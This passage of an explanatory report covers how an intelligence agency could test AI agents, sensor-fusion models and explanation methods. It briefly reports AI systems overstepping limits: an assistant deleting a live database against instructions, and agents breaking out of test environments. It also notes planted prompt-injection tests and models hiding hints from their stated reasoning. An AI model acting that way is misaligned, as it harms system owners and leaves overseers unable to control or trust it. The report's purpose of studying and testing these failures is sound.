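Agents also do worse on long tasks. In one benchmark that Angelidis and colleagues reviewed, the best agent was 7 percentage points less accurate than an expert's sequence of steps on tasks with two or three tool calls, and 56 points less accurate on tasks with 11 or more. The request to watch a port needs at least six steps, and a collection agent that works for days would need many more.

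### Why the test environment needs walls

Unlike an image model, an agent under test can act on a wrong answer. If the test copy of a tasking system is still connected to the real one, a mistaken request could turn a real satellite away from its target. Telling the agent not to do something is a weak safeguard. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

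In 2026, agents at two leading AI companies also reached systems outside their tests. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. No public information connects any of these incidents to the NRO.

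Containment also protects the results. Zhang and colleagues gave each run a fresh software container with no internet access, so an agent could not look up the answer or find files left by an earlier run. Leftover files would also make the runs depend on one another, so the pᵏ calculation would no longer apply.

The NRO's framework is harder to isolate because one of its functions is to search outside sources. Testers could replace those sources with recorded copies. They could also hide instructions in the copies to see whether the agent follows them, since an adversary could plant the same text on a public website. Rabanser and colleagues leave such attacks out of their reliability measures, so they would need a separate test.

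Before live use, Angelidis and colleagues propose replaying old emergency requests with the images available at the time, then running the agent in shadow mode. They knew of no published study that had done either with an agent for satellite images. An archive of old tasking requests would give the NRO plenty of material for replays, although the requests would not always show what users meant.

The NRO has not said whether it tests agents on the Ultra Dense Environment or how it isolates them. The cluster could run the language models, but the agents would also need working copies of the tasking system, the databases and the other software they call.

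## Combining data from different sensors

An agent that watches a port may need to combine radar images, photographs and intercepted radio signals to work out which ships are there. Scolese said this process, called data fusion, is much harder to test than checkout or tasking because users need answers in real time, people can't always check those answers right away, and nature or an adversary often obscures the measurements.

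Speed is the easiest of these problems to work around. Engineers can record the incoming data and replay it on a cluster later, as long as they preserve each measurement's original delay. Otherwise the model would get information earlier than it would in real use. Speed also affects who can catch a mistake. Scolese said analysts have time to trace data sources and investigate anomalies, while troops and first responders need information they can act on immediately.

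Replay does not help with obscured measurements. If cloud or camouflage hid an object from every sensor, the recording doesn't contain it either.

### The Red Dot programme

Scolese's example of successful fusion was Red Dot, which located roadside bombs for US troops in the wars that followed the 11 September 2001 attacks. Bruce Carlson, then the NRO's director, described it in Air Force Magazine's *Problem Solvers at the NRO* (2011). The system combined signals, images and other intelligence, then marked a possible bomb ahead with a red dot on a screen in a vehicle.

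The signals came from bombs that insurgents had set for electronic detonation, according to Parrish's *NRO Maintains Nation's Intel Satellite Edge* (2011). The Moscow Times' *Russia Watches as Secret Satellite Shop NRO Turns 50* reports that Red Dot matched the signals within minutes with data from blimps, drones and spy planes. Carlson would not explain the method. In *The classified program that's saving lives*, Ambinder guessed that the satellites sent out a signal that the bombs' electronics responded to, since a bomb emits very little power of its own.

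In September 2011, Carlson told reporters that Red Dot had been running for about six months and was about 80% effective. He did not define "effective", which may have meant that 80% of the dots marked real bombs (precision) or that the system found 80% of the bombs (recall). Time's *Hunting Down IEDs* reports that the system produced many false positives but the NRO removed most of them before warning troops. "If you just put a red dot every mile, nothing gets done," Carlson said. The filtering may also have removed some dots that marked real bombs.

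Red Dot could not have found 80% of all the bombs in Afghanistan from detonator signals alone. Declassified military figures in Small Arms Survey's *'Infernal Machines'* (2013) show that 47.8% of the bombs there in 2011 were types that the victim sets off, for example by stepping on a pressure plate. Another 21.6% were types that insurgents trigger from a distance, sometimes by wire instead of radio. The trigger was unknown for 28.3%. Even if all the bombs in these last two groups had used radio, detonator signals could have revealed only about half of the total.

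Officials also disagreed about how common electronically detonated bombs were. Carlson said they made up most roadside bombs, Zakaria reported for Reuters. Six months earlier, Michael Oates, the general in charge of the Pentagon's counter-bomb organisation, had said that fertiliser bombs and pressure plates accounted for 70% of attacks in Afghanistan. Pellerin (2011) reported in *Effective Bomb Attacks Decline in Afghanistan* that remotely controlled bombs were a very small share. According to Small Arms Survey, jamming can push insurgents back to wires and pressure plates. A system that finds radio detonators would give them the same incentive.

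Casualty trends don't show whether Red Dot worked. Oates said the share of bomb attacks that were effective fell from 25% to 16% between August 2010 and January 2011, but according to Carlson, Red Dot didn't start until around March. Oates credited surveillance blimps, better training and protective equipment, and an increase in route-clearance companies from 12 or 13 to 75 within a year. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported that in June 2011 troops found and cleared 55% of bombs before they exploded, but that figure covers every method, including tips from Afghans.

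Congress's auditors, the GAO, found in *Warfighter Support* (2012) that the Pentagon had no comprehensive, data-driven assessment of whether its counter-bomb efforts were working. The published summary does not mention Red Dot. Even a secret tactic can be assessed, though. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, says one of its analysts plotted the time of every bomb explosion and removed the periods when a secret tactic was in use, which left a control group.

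No such study of Red Dot appears to be public. Scolese said in 2026 that it had "saved countless lives" but gave no figures. It probably helped troops find some bombs, but the public evidence for its accuracy consists of statements by two NRO directors.

### Measurements, objects and conclusions

When a radar satellite, a camera and a radio receiver all observe the same vehicle, software can combine their raw measurements, for example by laying the radar image over the photograph and giving both to one model. This keeps faint clues that neither image would reveal alone, but the vehicle has to appear in the same place in both. Testers therefore need to check how much misalignment the model can tolerate.

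Software can instead detect objects in each sensor's data and then match them. The typical mistake is a wrong match. If the receiver locates a radio to within 500 metres and the radar shows three vehicles in that area, the software may match the radio to the wrong one. More accurate locations make this less likely. Carlson said in 2011 that the NRO could once locate a push-to-talk radio only to within about 3 miles, but had since improved this to metres. Testers can measure the error rate with scenes in which they know which signal belongs to which vehicle.

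Another option is to combine only each system's conclusions, such as "probably a launcher." This needs little communication and suits agencies that won't share raw data. However, conclusions often arrive without the evidence behind them, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice.

Neural networks don't always fit this division. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, studied five systems, most of which process each sensor's data separately and then merge internal features, which are more abstract than pixels but are not yet detected objects. The NRO has not said at which level it fuses data. Parrish reported Carlson's view that the agency's ability to fuse data had grown tenfold but was still "five orders of magnitude" below what it needed. Carlson did not explain how he measured this ability.

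### Combining evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a new piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a report occurs when the claim is true than when it is false.

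Suppose 1% of the large vehicles in an area are missile launchers, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. Radar software reports "missile launcher" for 80% of launchers and 4% of other vehicles, which is a ratio of 20. After a radar report, the odds are 20 to 99, and the probability is

20 / (20 + 99) ≈ 17%

An independent signals report then favours "missile launcher" 10 to 1. The odds rise to 200 to 99, and the probability is

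200 / (200 + 99) ≈ 67%

Among 10,000 vehicles, 100 would be launchers. The radar software would flag 80 of these and 396 of the other vehicles. If the signals software flags half of all launchers and 5% of other vehicles, both programs would flag 40 launchers and about 20 other vehicles. About two thirds of the vehicles flagged by both would then be launchers.

The prior matters as much as the sensors. The same two reports give a 17% probability that a vehicle is a launcher in an area where one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, and a 96% probability where one in ten is. Software that uses the prior from a missile base to judge traffic on an ordinary road will raise far too many alarms, even if both sensors work properly.

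### Counting the same evidence twice

The signals report might not be independent of the radar report. If the signals team read the radar report and passed on its conclusion, the signals report adds no new evidence. Its likelihood ratio, given the radar report, is then 1, and the correct probability is still 17%. Software that treats the two reports as independent would give 67%.

The press coverage of Red Dot has a similar problem. Time, Zakaria and Parrish all reported that the programme was 80% effective, but their reports don't independently confirm the figure because all three got it from Carlson's remarks to reporters that September. Armed Forces Journal's *Openness at NRO* (2011) praised Red Dot the following month, also based on what Carlson had told reporters.

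Automated systems can hide such repetition. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists several reasons robots' estimates may be related, including shared starting assumptions, overlapping observations and relayed information. If satellite A sends an estimate to satellite B, which blends it with its own data and sends it back, A may count its own measurement again. The NRO may face more of these loops in future. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency and the NSA are restructuring how they collect and process signals so they can fuse data across domains.

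Testers can look for double counting by sending one measurement into the system by two routes and checking that the system's confidence does not rise. Engineers can prevent double counting by attaching to each report a list of the measurements behind it, so that software can remove duplicates. Secrecy may prevent this if an agency will share a conclusion but not its sources.

Covariance intersection is a cautious method for cases where nobody knows how closely two estimates are related. It works on quantities such as position that come with a variance, the square of the typical error. Normally, software combines two independent estimates by adding the inverses of their variances. Covariance intersection first gives them weights that add up to 1:

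1/P = ω/P_A + (1 − ω)/P_B

x = P × (ω × x_A/P_A + (1 − ω) × x_B/P_B)

Here x_A and x_B are the two estimates, P_A and P_B are their variances, and x and P are the combined estimate and its variance. Engineers choose ω, a number between 0 and 1, usually to minimize the combined uncertainty.

In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), two estimates each have a variance of 1. Combining them as if they were independent gives a variance of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. Covariance intersection gives 1 whatever the weights, so it shows no gain in precision, which is correct if one estimate is a copy of the other.

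Covariance intersection can still improve a position estimate if the sensors have different strengths. Suppose one sensor is accurate to 10 metres east–west but only 100 metres north–south, and the other is the reverse. With equal weights, the method gives a typical error of about 14 metres in both directions. If the estimates were known to be independent, the error would be about 10 metres.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that the result is consistent, meaning it does not understate the uncertainty, however closely the inputs are related. This depends on each sensor reporting its own uncertainty accurately. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the method as pessimistic because it treats all the sources as fully correlated. If engineers weighted the two launcher reports this way, the probability of a launcher would be between 9% and 17%, even if the reports were independent and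 the right answer was 67%. An agency that did this everywhere would miss launchers, so it is worth finding out which sources are independent.

### Checking whether the probabilities are right

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. To measure this, testers group predictions with similar probabilities and count how many came true. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions of about 70% and 55 come true, a gap of 15 percentage points. It also makes 300 predictions of about 20% and 45 come true, which is 15%, a gap of 5 points. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions, is called the expected calibration error:

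(100 × 15 + 300 × 5) / 400 = 7.5 percentage points

Some gaps are due to chance. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 independent predictions of 70%, between 61 and 79 will usually come true. A count of 55 therefore suggests real overconfidence, while 65 would not.

Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that gave every vehicle in the launcher example a 1% probability would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish launchers from other vehicles. Testers therefore also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 1% model would score 0.0099, and a calibrated model that used the radar reports would score about 0.0087. The difference looks small because launchers are rare.

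Calibration tests can expose double counting, because vehicles that the software rates at 67% would turn out to be launchers only 17% of the time. But an average can hide errors that cancel out. A model that always gives 70% confidence might be right 90% of the time in clear weather and 50% in haze. If half the images are hazy, it will appear calibrated. Testers should check each condition separately, as well as each combination of sensors.

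### Substitutes for ground truth

All these scores require knowing what was really there. When no complete record exists, engineers can use partial substitutes. The NRO has not said which it uses. Scolese also wants to understand how models reach their answers.

Engineers can sometimes check a prediction later, when a cloud clears, a bomb explodes or an inspector visits the site. However, the prediction often affects whether anyone finds out if it was right. If troops avoid a place with a red dot, they never learn whether it had a bomb. Suppose they search 40 of 100 marked places and find bombs in 32. The dots were right in 80% of the places searched, but if the troops chose the most convincing dots, the figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. Engineers learn about bombs the system missed only if they explode or someone finds them another way. Searching a random sample of places,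 including unmarked ones, would remove much of this bias, but few commanders would want to use bomb-disposal teams that way.

An agency can also test the fused model on a staged scene, with vehicles parked on a test range and some covered with camouflage nets. The engineers know what is there and can change one thing at a time. The joint exercises that Povak called for could provide more realistic targets, with crews who move around and try to hide. But a staged scene includes only the tricks that its organisers know, and US crews may not hide their vehicles the way an adversary would. Testing on 30 vehicles in one desert on one day also gives much less information than 30 independent trials.

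Simulated scenes can provide many more cases. But if the simulator generates radar and camera errors independently, the test will make the fused model look better than it is, because real sensors can be wrong for the same reason. The builders have to include shared causes of error, such as decoys, faulty maps and unsynchronized clocks, and guess how common these are.

Engineers can also withhold one sensor's data, predict it from the others, and compare the prediction with what the sensor recorded. If a photograph and radio signals suggest a launcher, the radar should show a strong echo of about the right length. This test doesn't require visiting the site, so engineers can repeat it whenever several sensors observe the same place.

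A mismatch may come from an error in the software that predicts the missing data, rather than from a wrong fused conclusion. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Robust Optical-SAR Object Detection under Missing Modalities* that existing detectors became much less accurate even when a neural network rebuilt the missing photographs or radar images from the other sensor's data. A good match can also mislead, since a decoy might resemble a real launcher in every sensor's data. A correct radar prediction also does not show whether the launcher holds a missile.

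### Missing and misaligned images

Recent experiments show how fused models behave when something goes wrong with one input. In *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical–SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested object detectors on 112,174 pairs of satellite photographs and radar images. They simulated a missing sensor by replacing its image with a blank. The table shows mean average precision, which counts a detection as correct if it overlaps the labelled object well enough.

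| Detector | Training data | Both images | Radar only | Photograph only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMIDet | Complete pairs | 87.4% | 15.5% | 34.6% |
| CFT | Complete pairs | 87.6% | 17.9% | 35.3% |
| CFT | Some images blank | 74.6% | 22.4% | 42.8% |
| CFT with a router | Some images blank | 87.8% | 31.7% | 57.3% |

The first two detectors scored well with both images and badly when either was missing, partly because their training included no blank images. The results therefore do not show how well a detector built only for radar would do. Blanking out some of the training images made CFT more robust but lowered its score on complete pairs by 13 percentage points. Adding a router, a small network that adjusts how much each sensor contributes, recovered that loss.

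Even so, the best version in the table scored only 31.7% with radar alone. On a second collection, which contained only oil tanks, the same version scored 79.2% with radar alone and 97.6% with both images. Testers therefore need to repeat the test for each type of target.

The researchers also shifted the radar images sideways without changing their content. A shift of 2 pixels barely affected a simple detector, but a shift of 16 pixels, about 3% of the image's width, lowered its score from 58.2% to 43.2%. With a router, the score fell from 64.1% to 53.8%. The router reduced the radar's average weight from 0.78 to 0.39 as the shift grew. These weights are not calibrated probabilities, so 0.39 does not mean the radar had a 39% chance of being right.

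*SOMA-1M* (2026) reports that uneven terrain makes small misalignments between photographs and radar images extremely common. Poor calibration can cause larger ones. The 87-metre shift from a pointing error of one hundredth of a degree is about 17 pixels if each pixel covers 5 metres. A satellite can therefore produce sharp images that are good enough for an analyst but harm a model that combines them with data from other sensors.

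Adding a sensor can also make a particular answer worse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared results image by image for three detectors they had trained with some blank inputs. On 21% to 29% of the images, fusion did worse than the better of the two sensors alone. Routers reduced this to between 13% and 17%. Nobody knows in advance which sensor will do better on a given image, so fusion may still be the best choice overall. But an average score would not reveal these failures, and testers can find them only by also running the detector on each sensor's data separately.

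Partial damage had a smaller effect than a missing sensor. With artificial clouds over the photographs, CFT scored 65.2% without a router and 77.6% with one. The researchers made the clouds by blending blurred bright shapes into the photographs, so real clouds might give different results.

### Deceptive inputs

An adversary can choose what to hide and what to show, unlike cloud, which hides a target by chance. Carlson told reporters in 2011 that North Korea "works really hard to deceive us". Most published experiments on deceiving fused sensors concern self-driving cars, whose sensors an attacker can reach from the roadside.

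Zhou and colleagues simulated eight kinds of interference with a car's camera and three with its radar, attacking one sensor at a time. The camera attacks included motion blur, which an attacker can cause by aiming sound at the camera's stabiliser, and distortion from an extra lens. Even moderate camera attacks severely degraded the systems' ability to detect objects and judge distances, although the radar data were intact. The radar attacks did less harm, which the researchers attribute mainly to the systems' heavy reliance on the camera and to filters that limit the effect of bad radar readings. A system with two sensors may therefore depend almost entirely on one, and testers can discover this by interfering with each sensor in turn.

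An attacker can also fool several sensors at once. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which a 3D-printed object evaded every tested detector that combined a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. In another study, false laser returns compromised all eight widely used perception programs tested, some of which also used a camera. *SoK* (2026) proposes an attack that puts false camera and lidar signals in the same place, so that both sensors agree on an object that doesn't exist. A check that looks only for disagreement between sensors would miss this attack. The paper also notes that relatively little research exists on attacks designed specifically for sensor fusion.

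An adversary can put a decoy with metal reflectors and a radio transmitter on the ground more easily than it can reach the sensors of a satellite hundreds of kilometres away. Suppose 50 of the 9,900 other vehicles in the launcher example are decoys that always trigger both reports. The vehicles that trigger both are now 40 launchers, 50 decoys and about 20 ordinary vehicles. The probability that such a vehicle is a launcher falls from 67% to 36%, even though neither sensor's report is copied from the other's. Software that learned its likelihood ratios before the decoys arrived would still give 67%.

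A third sensor that detects engine heat would expose decoys that have no heater. The adversary could add heaters, but each decoy would then cost more and need power. To test the fused model against decoys, the NRO could have a separate team build some without telling the model's developers how they work, then count how many fool the model. The team would need to keep changing the design, because developers could otherwise train the model to recognise those particular decoys.

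## Explaining how a model reached its output

Testers often can't find out whether a fused answer was right, so Scolese wants to know how the model arrived at it. "We must understand how we got to the product," he told the symposium, according to Breaking Defense. In his prepared text, he said the NRO has to look inside the "black box" of AI, a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they can't follow, to maintain trust in its data. He called explainability a major concern and an open area of research. Breaking Defense reported that the agency is expanding its research on how analysts can trace a model's conclusions, but the NRO has not said which methods it uses.

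### Tracing data, explaining an answer, understanding a model

Scolese's remarks conflate three tasks. The easiest is data tracing, or recording what went into an answer. In March 2026, the NRO quoted him as saying that users should be able to confirm that "it came from this point and it ended up here".

If a model reports a warship at a pier, a good record would list the image, the satellite, the time, the calibration file, the model version and the confidence threshold. Ordinary software can keep such a record even if nobody understands the model. If an engineer later finds a mistake in the calibration file, the record shows which reports relied on that file. The record doesn't show which part of the image led to the answer "warship".

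Explaining that one answer means finding out whether the ship's hull, its shadow or the pier led the model to it. Understanding the model in general is even harder, because it means knowing how the model would treat images nobody has tried, such as whether it would call every large ship at a naval pier a warship. An explanation of one answer can suggest a rule like this but can't establish it. Scolese wants systems to be both "auditable" and "understandable to users". Good records may satisfy an auditor without making the model any easier to understand.

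### The main methods

A heat map colours the parts of an image that raised the score for a particular answer. Grad-CAM, a common method, uses the coarse grids that an image network computes from a picture, each of which responds to some pattern. It calculates how strongly each grid affects the score, adds the grids together using those effects as weights, and keeps only the positive values. Since each grid gets a single weight, separate objects can blur together. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) cites a scene with five aeroplanes in which Grad-CAM highlighted only one.

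Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time, runs the model again and records how far the score drops. LIME hides many combinations of patches and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. The results of both methods depend on what replaces the hidden part. When Klotz and colleagues covered some of a field with a black square, the model's confidence that it was farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99. Real images don't contain black squares, so the model's response to one means little. *On Thin Ice* (2025) adds another test, which looks for the smallest edit to an aerial image that makes the detector miss an animal.

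Attribution methods divide a model's output score among its inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network and shares out a fixed total, so a large area gets less relevance per pixel than a small one. In one scene with farmland and buildings, the highest relevance values were 0.02 for farmland and 0.18 for buildings, although the model's confidence was about the same for both.

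Some models are designed so that people can see how they reach an answer. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts features that people have named, such as the number of engines on an aircraft, and then uses them to choose an answer. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) notes that such methods often need experts to define and label the features in advance, and that experts may not know all the relevant ones.

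Sharma instead studied the internal features of a network that recognised 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrote each list of 768 internal numbers as a list of 8,192, most of them zero. Some of the new numbers responded to recognisable parts, such as cabin windows or biplane struts. One responded mainly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and only on Boeing 737s, which a heat map over the landing gear would not have revealed.

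| Method | What testers need | Time per image (Klotz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | The model's weights | 0.12 seconds |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | The model's weights | 0.38 seconds |
| Occlusion | Repeated runs of the model | 2.04 seconds |
| LIME | Repeated runs of the model | 28.63 seconds |
| Concept bottleneck | A purpose-built model and labelled concepts | Not tested |
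| Sparse autoencoder | The model's internal values and a second network | Not tested |

### One detection explained in two ways

Suppose the detector gives the warship at the pier a score of 0.90. A tester covers the ship, the pier or both with the image's average colour and runs the detector again. (The numbers are invented.)

| Visible parts | Score |
|---|---|
| Ship and pier | 0.90 |
| Ship only | 0.50 |
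| Pier only | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Covering the ship lowers the detector's score from 0.90 to 0.30, so occlusion assigns the ship a value of 0.60. It assigns the pier 0.40. These values add up to 1.00, more than the score itself, because the detector gives an especially high score when a ship and a pier appear together, and occlusion counts that extra amount twice.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this. They add the parts in every possible order and average what each part contributes:

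ship = [(0.50 − 0.05) + (0.90 − 0.30)] / 2 = 0.525

pier = [(0.30 − 0.05) + (0.90 − 0.50)] / 2 = 0.325

These add up to 0.85, the difference between seeing everything and seeing neither part. The pier accounts for 38% of it.

Both methods show that the detector relies heavily on the pier, but its answer may still be right, since warships do moor at naval piers. The tester can next try the detector on cargo ships at the same pier and on warships at sea.

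### Radar models that recognise the background

Researchers found a similar problem in MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces warnings about it to 2004, when Schumacher and Rosenbach showed that several methods scored well by using the ground around the vehicles, which was the same in the training and test images. Heiligers and Huizing later applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that the network relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicle types.

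Later studies measured the effect with Shapley values. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used the background's share to measure how far a network had fitted to irrelevant detail. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) reported a share of 55.7% for the worst network. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) describes a training method that cut the share to under 10% in every network tested, with a slight loss of accuracy.

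Shaya used a simpler check that needs no explanation method. He trained separate networks on whole images, images with the vehicle blanked out, and images showing only the vehicle. He also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of images covering 40 civilian vehicle types.

| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
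| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The 73.3% result shows that a network can often identify the vehicle from the ground alone. It came from a separate network, so it doesn't show how much the one trained on whole images relied on the ground. The new scenes are better evidence of that. Removing their backgrounds raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, so the background had been misleading the network. Accuracy was still only 30.8%, so the background was not the only problem.

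A foundation model trained on radar images did no better. On MSTAR, it matched the ordinary network's 99.1% accuracy on whole images, but scored 79.2% with the vehicle removed, 6 points more than the ordinary network. A buyer who compared only the usual accuracy figures would have seen no difference between them.

### Do explanations reflect what the model used?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's behaviour on a particular input. When the model's answer is wrong, a faithful explanation shows the bad reasons behind it. An explanation can be convincing but unfaithful, for example if it attributes the output to a ship's hull when the model relied on the pier.

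One early check, from 2018, replaces a model's learned weights with random ones. If the heat map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned. Another common check deletes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes a version for object detectors that multiplies the fraction of the score that remains by the overlap between the old and new boxes. If the score halves and the boxes overlap by half, the result is 0.25. A lower result suggests a better explanation.

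Remote-sensing researchers rarely measure the quality of their explanations of model outputs. Klotz and colleagues cite a review of about 200 publications in which only 16 did so. Most of the others relied on people judging whether a map looked right, which favours maps that match expectations.

To test how well the checks work, Klotz and colleagues applied ten of them to five explanation methods and to a "map" of random numbers, using three sets of satellite images. One faithfulness check measures the correlation between the importance assigned to pixels and the drop in the model's score after those pixels are deleted. Random maps scored 0.37 to 0.44 on this check, while the real methods scored 0.53 to 0.81. The real methods' maps therefore contain information about the model, though the gap was sometimes small.

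Other checks were less reassuring. On one measure of how stable an explanation is when the image changes slightly, the random map beat every real method on two of the three image sets. The deletion checks worked poorly on large, repetitive areas, because a model can still recognise a forest with a tenth of it deleted. Klotz and colleagues got more reliable results by deleting the least important parts first and filling the gaps with average values instead of black. They recommend Grad-CAM as a starting point but point out that there is no ground truth for explanations.

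Accepted checks can also contradict each other. Suppose a detector can recognise a launcher from either its outline or its shadow, and an explanation names only the outline. If a tester hides everything except the outline, the detector's score stays high, so the explanation seems complete. But the score also stays high if the tester hides only the outline, because the shadow is still visible, and the explanation then seems wrong. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such checks can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. It argues that the choice of check has to depend on what people will use the explanation for. An analyst who wants to know whether a detection depends on the pier needs the check that hides the pier.

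An agency can set a minimum standard. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) accepts a heat map only if deleting the areas it highlights changes the score more than deleting areas chosen without using the model, by a margin too large to be chance. But passing such a test doesn't prove the map is right. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) calls verifying these maps an open research question, much as Scolese did.

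Comparisons with partly random versions have also raised doubts about sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at random values, so it could not properly learn a language model's features. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of the features when some were much more common than others.

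Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) found a similar result with two foundation models for satellite data in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Most features looked simple, but so did those from an autoencoder with a random dictionary. Training did make reconstruction of the original data much more accurate. The researchers also tried using the features to detect unfamiliar inputs, which would be valuable to an agency whose targets keep changing, but concluded the method was not yet reliable enough for practical use.

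### Language models' stated reasons

Language models can explain themselves in words, which makes their answers seem easier to check. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered once without a hint and again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

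It did so in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The figure fell to 35.5% when the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. A second scoring method gave an overall figure of 82.6%, so the measured size of the problem depends partly on the scoring method.

A rough keyword search found hints in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. An analyst who read only an AI agent's summary could miss an influence that was visible in the agent's notes. If the NRO keeps those notes with the record of the data, investigators could look for such influences later.

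Self-explanations still contain useful information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models that read another model's explanations became better at predicting how it would answer related questions. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is consistent with Young's result, since explanations can be informative on average even if some leave out the decisive reason.

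*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model's explanations, like its answers, can change from run to run, so one run is weak evidence of faithfulness. The paper also cites research in which asking for an explanation made the answers less accurate. If analysts will use an agent with explanations switched on, testers should therefore measure its accuracy with them on.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

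A faithful explanation is of little use if analysts don't notice what is wrong with it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of help on visual reasoning puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer improved people's accuracy, but adding heat maps, written explanations or probabilities brought no clear further gain. People shown written explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those shown a simple probability instead accepted 75.8% of the correct answers and recovered from 37.5% of the wrong ones.

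The differences in recovery were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), so they only suggest that explanations may make people too trusting. A larger test would need about 64 independent wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 16.2% and 37.5%, and more if each person judges several answers.

Other studies also suggest that explanations do not reliably help people judge an AI's output. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), visual explanations did not significantly improve people's ability to tell when to follow the AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. However, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which explanations of causes helped people notice when the AI was wrong. People were also more likely to question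 an answer when a picture and a written explanation disagreed.

Intelligence analysts have training and often more time than puzzle-solvers, and further training can improve how they examine evidence. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a 30-minute course raised analysts' accuracy at telling real photographs from AI-generated ones by about 11 percentage points. That study did not give them explanations from a model. The NRO and the NGA could test the effect of explanations by giving some analysts detections with heat maps and others only the detections, adding known errors to both sets, and counting how many errors each group catches. Average accuracy alone could hide a rise in accepted errors, because most detections would be right.

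### Should trust rest on explanations or on test results?

Supporters of readable models argue that people who make high-stakes decisions need to see the real reasons for an answer, not a second program's guess at them. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) illustrates the difference with loan data. Explanations taken directly from a rule-based model never contradicted it, while LIME's explanations predicted a positive decision in up to 19.8% of the cases where the model gave a negative one.

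Loan data come in a few named columns, such as income and debt, but a satellite image has millions of pixels. Rules about single pixels would mean nothing to an analyst, and rules about engines or gun turrets need other software, usually another neural network, to find those parts first. An explanation built into an image model also still needs testing. *Soft-CAM* (2025) describes medical models that produce their own heat maps, and it tests those maps by covering the highlighted patches to see whether the model's confidence falls. An adversary who obtained readable rules could also use them to design better decoys.

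The opposing view is that measured performance justifies trust, and that a plausible explanation of the model can weaken people's judgement. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* proposes making users stop and consider why a recommendation might be wrong. Calibration after launch supports this view, since engineers can test it against surveyed points.

Shaya's results partly support both sides. The network's 99.1% score on one set of images was little guide to how it would do in new places, and so a poor reason to trust it. However, he exposed this weakness with better tests rather than heat maps. Where ground truth exists, tests on new scenes and with the background removed are probably stronger evidence than explanations, which are most useful for suggesting what to test.

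Ground truth is often missing in fusion, which weakens the argument for relying on a model's performance. Faithfulness checks compare the model's answers before and after a change to its inputs, so testers can run them without knowing whether an object was really a launcher.

In the earlier launcher example, the probability was 1% with no reports, 17% with the radar report alone, 9% with the signals report alone and 67% with both. Shapley values divide the 66-point rise into about 37 points for radar and 29 for signals. This split accurately describes the software's calculation, but it would be the same if the signals team had copied the radar report, which would make the 67% far too high. Data tracing would reveal the copying, but neither method would reveal a decoy that caused both reports.

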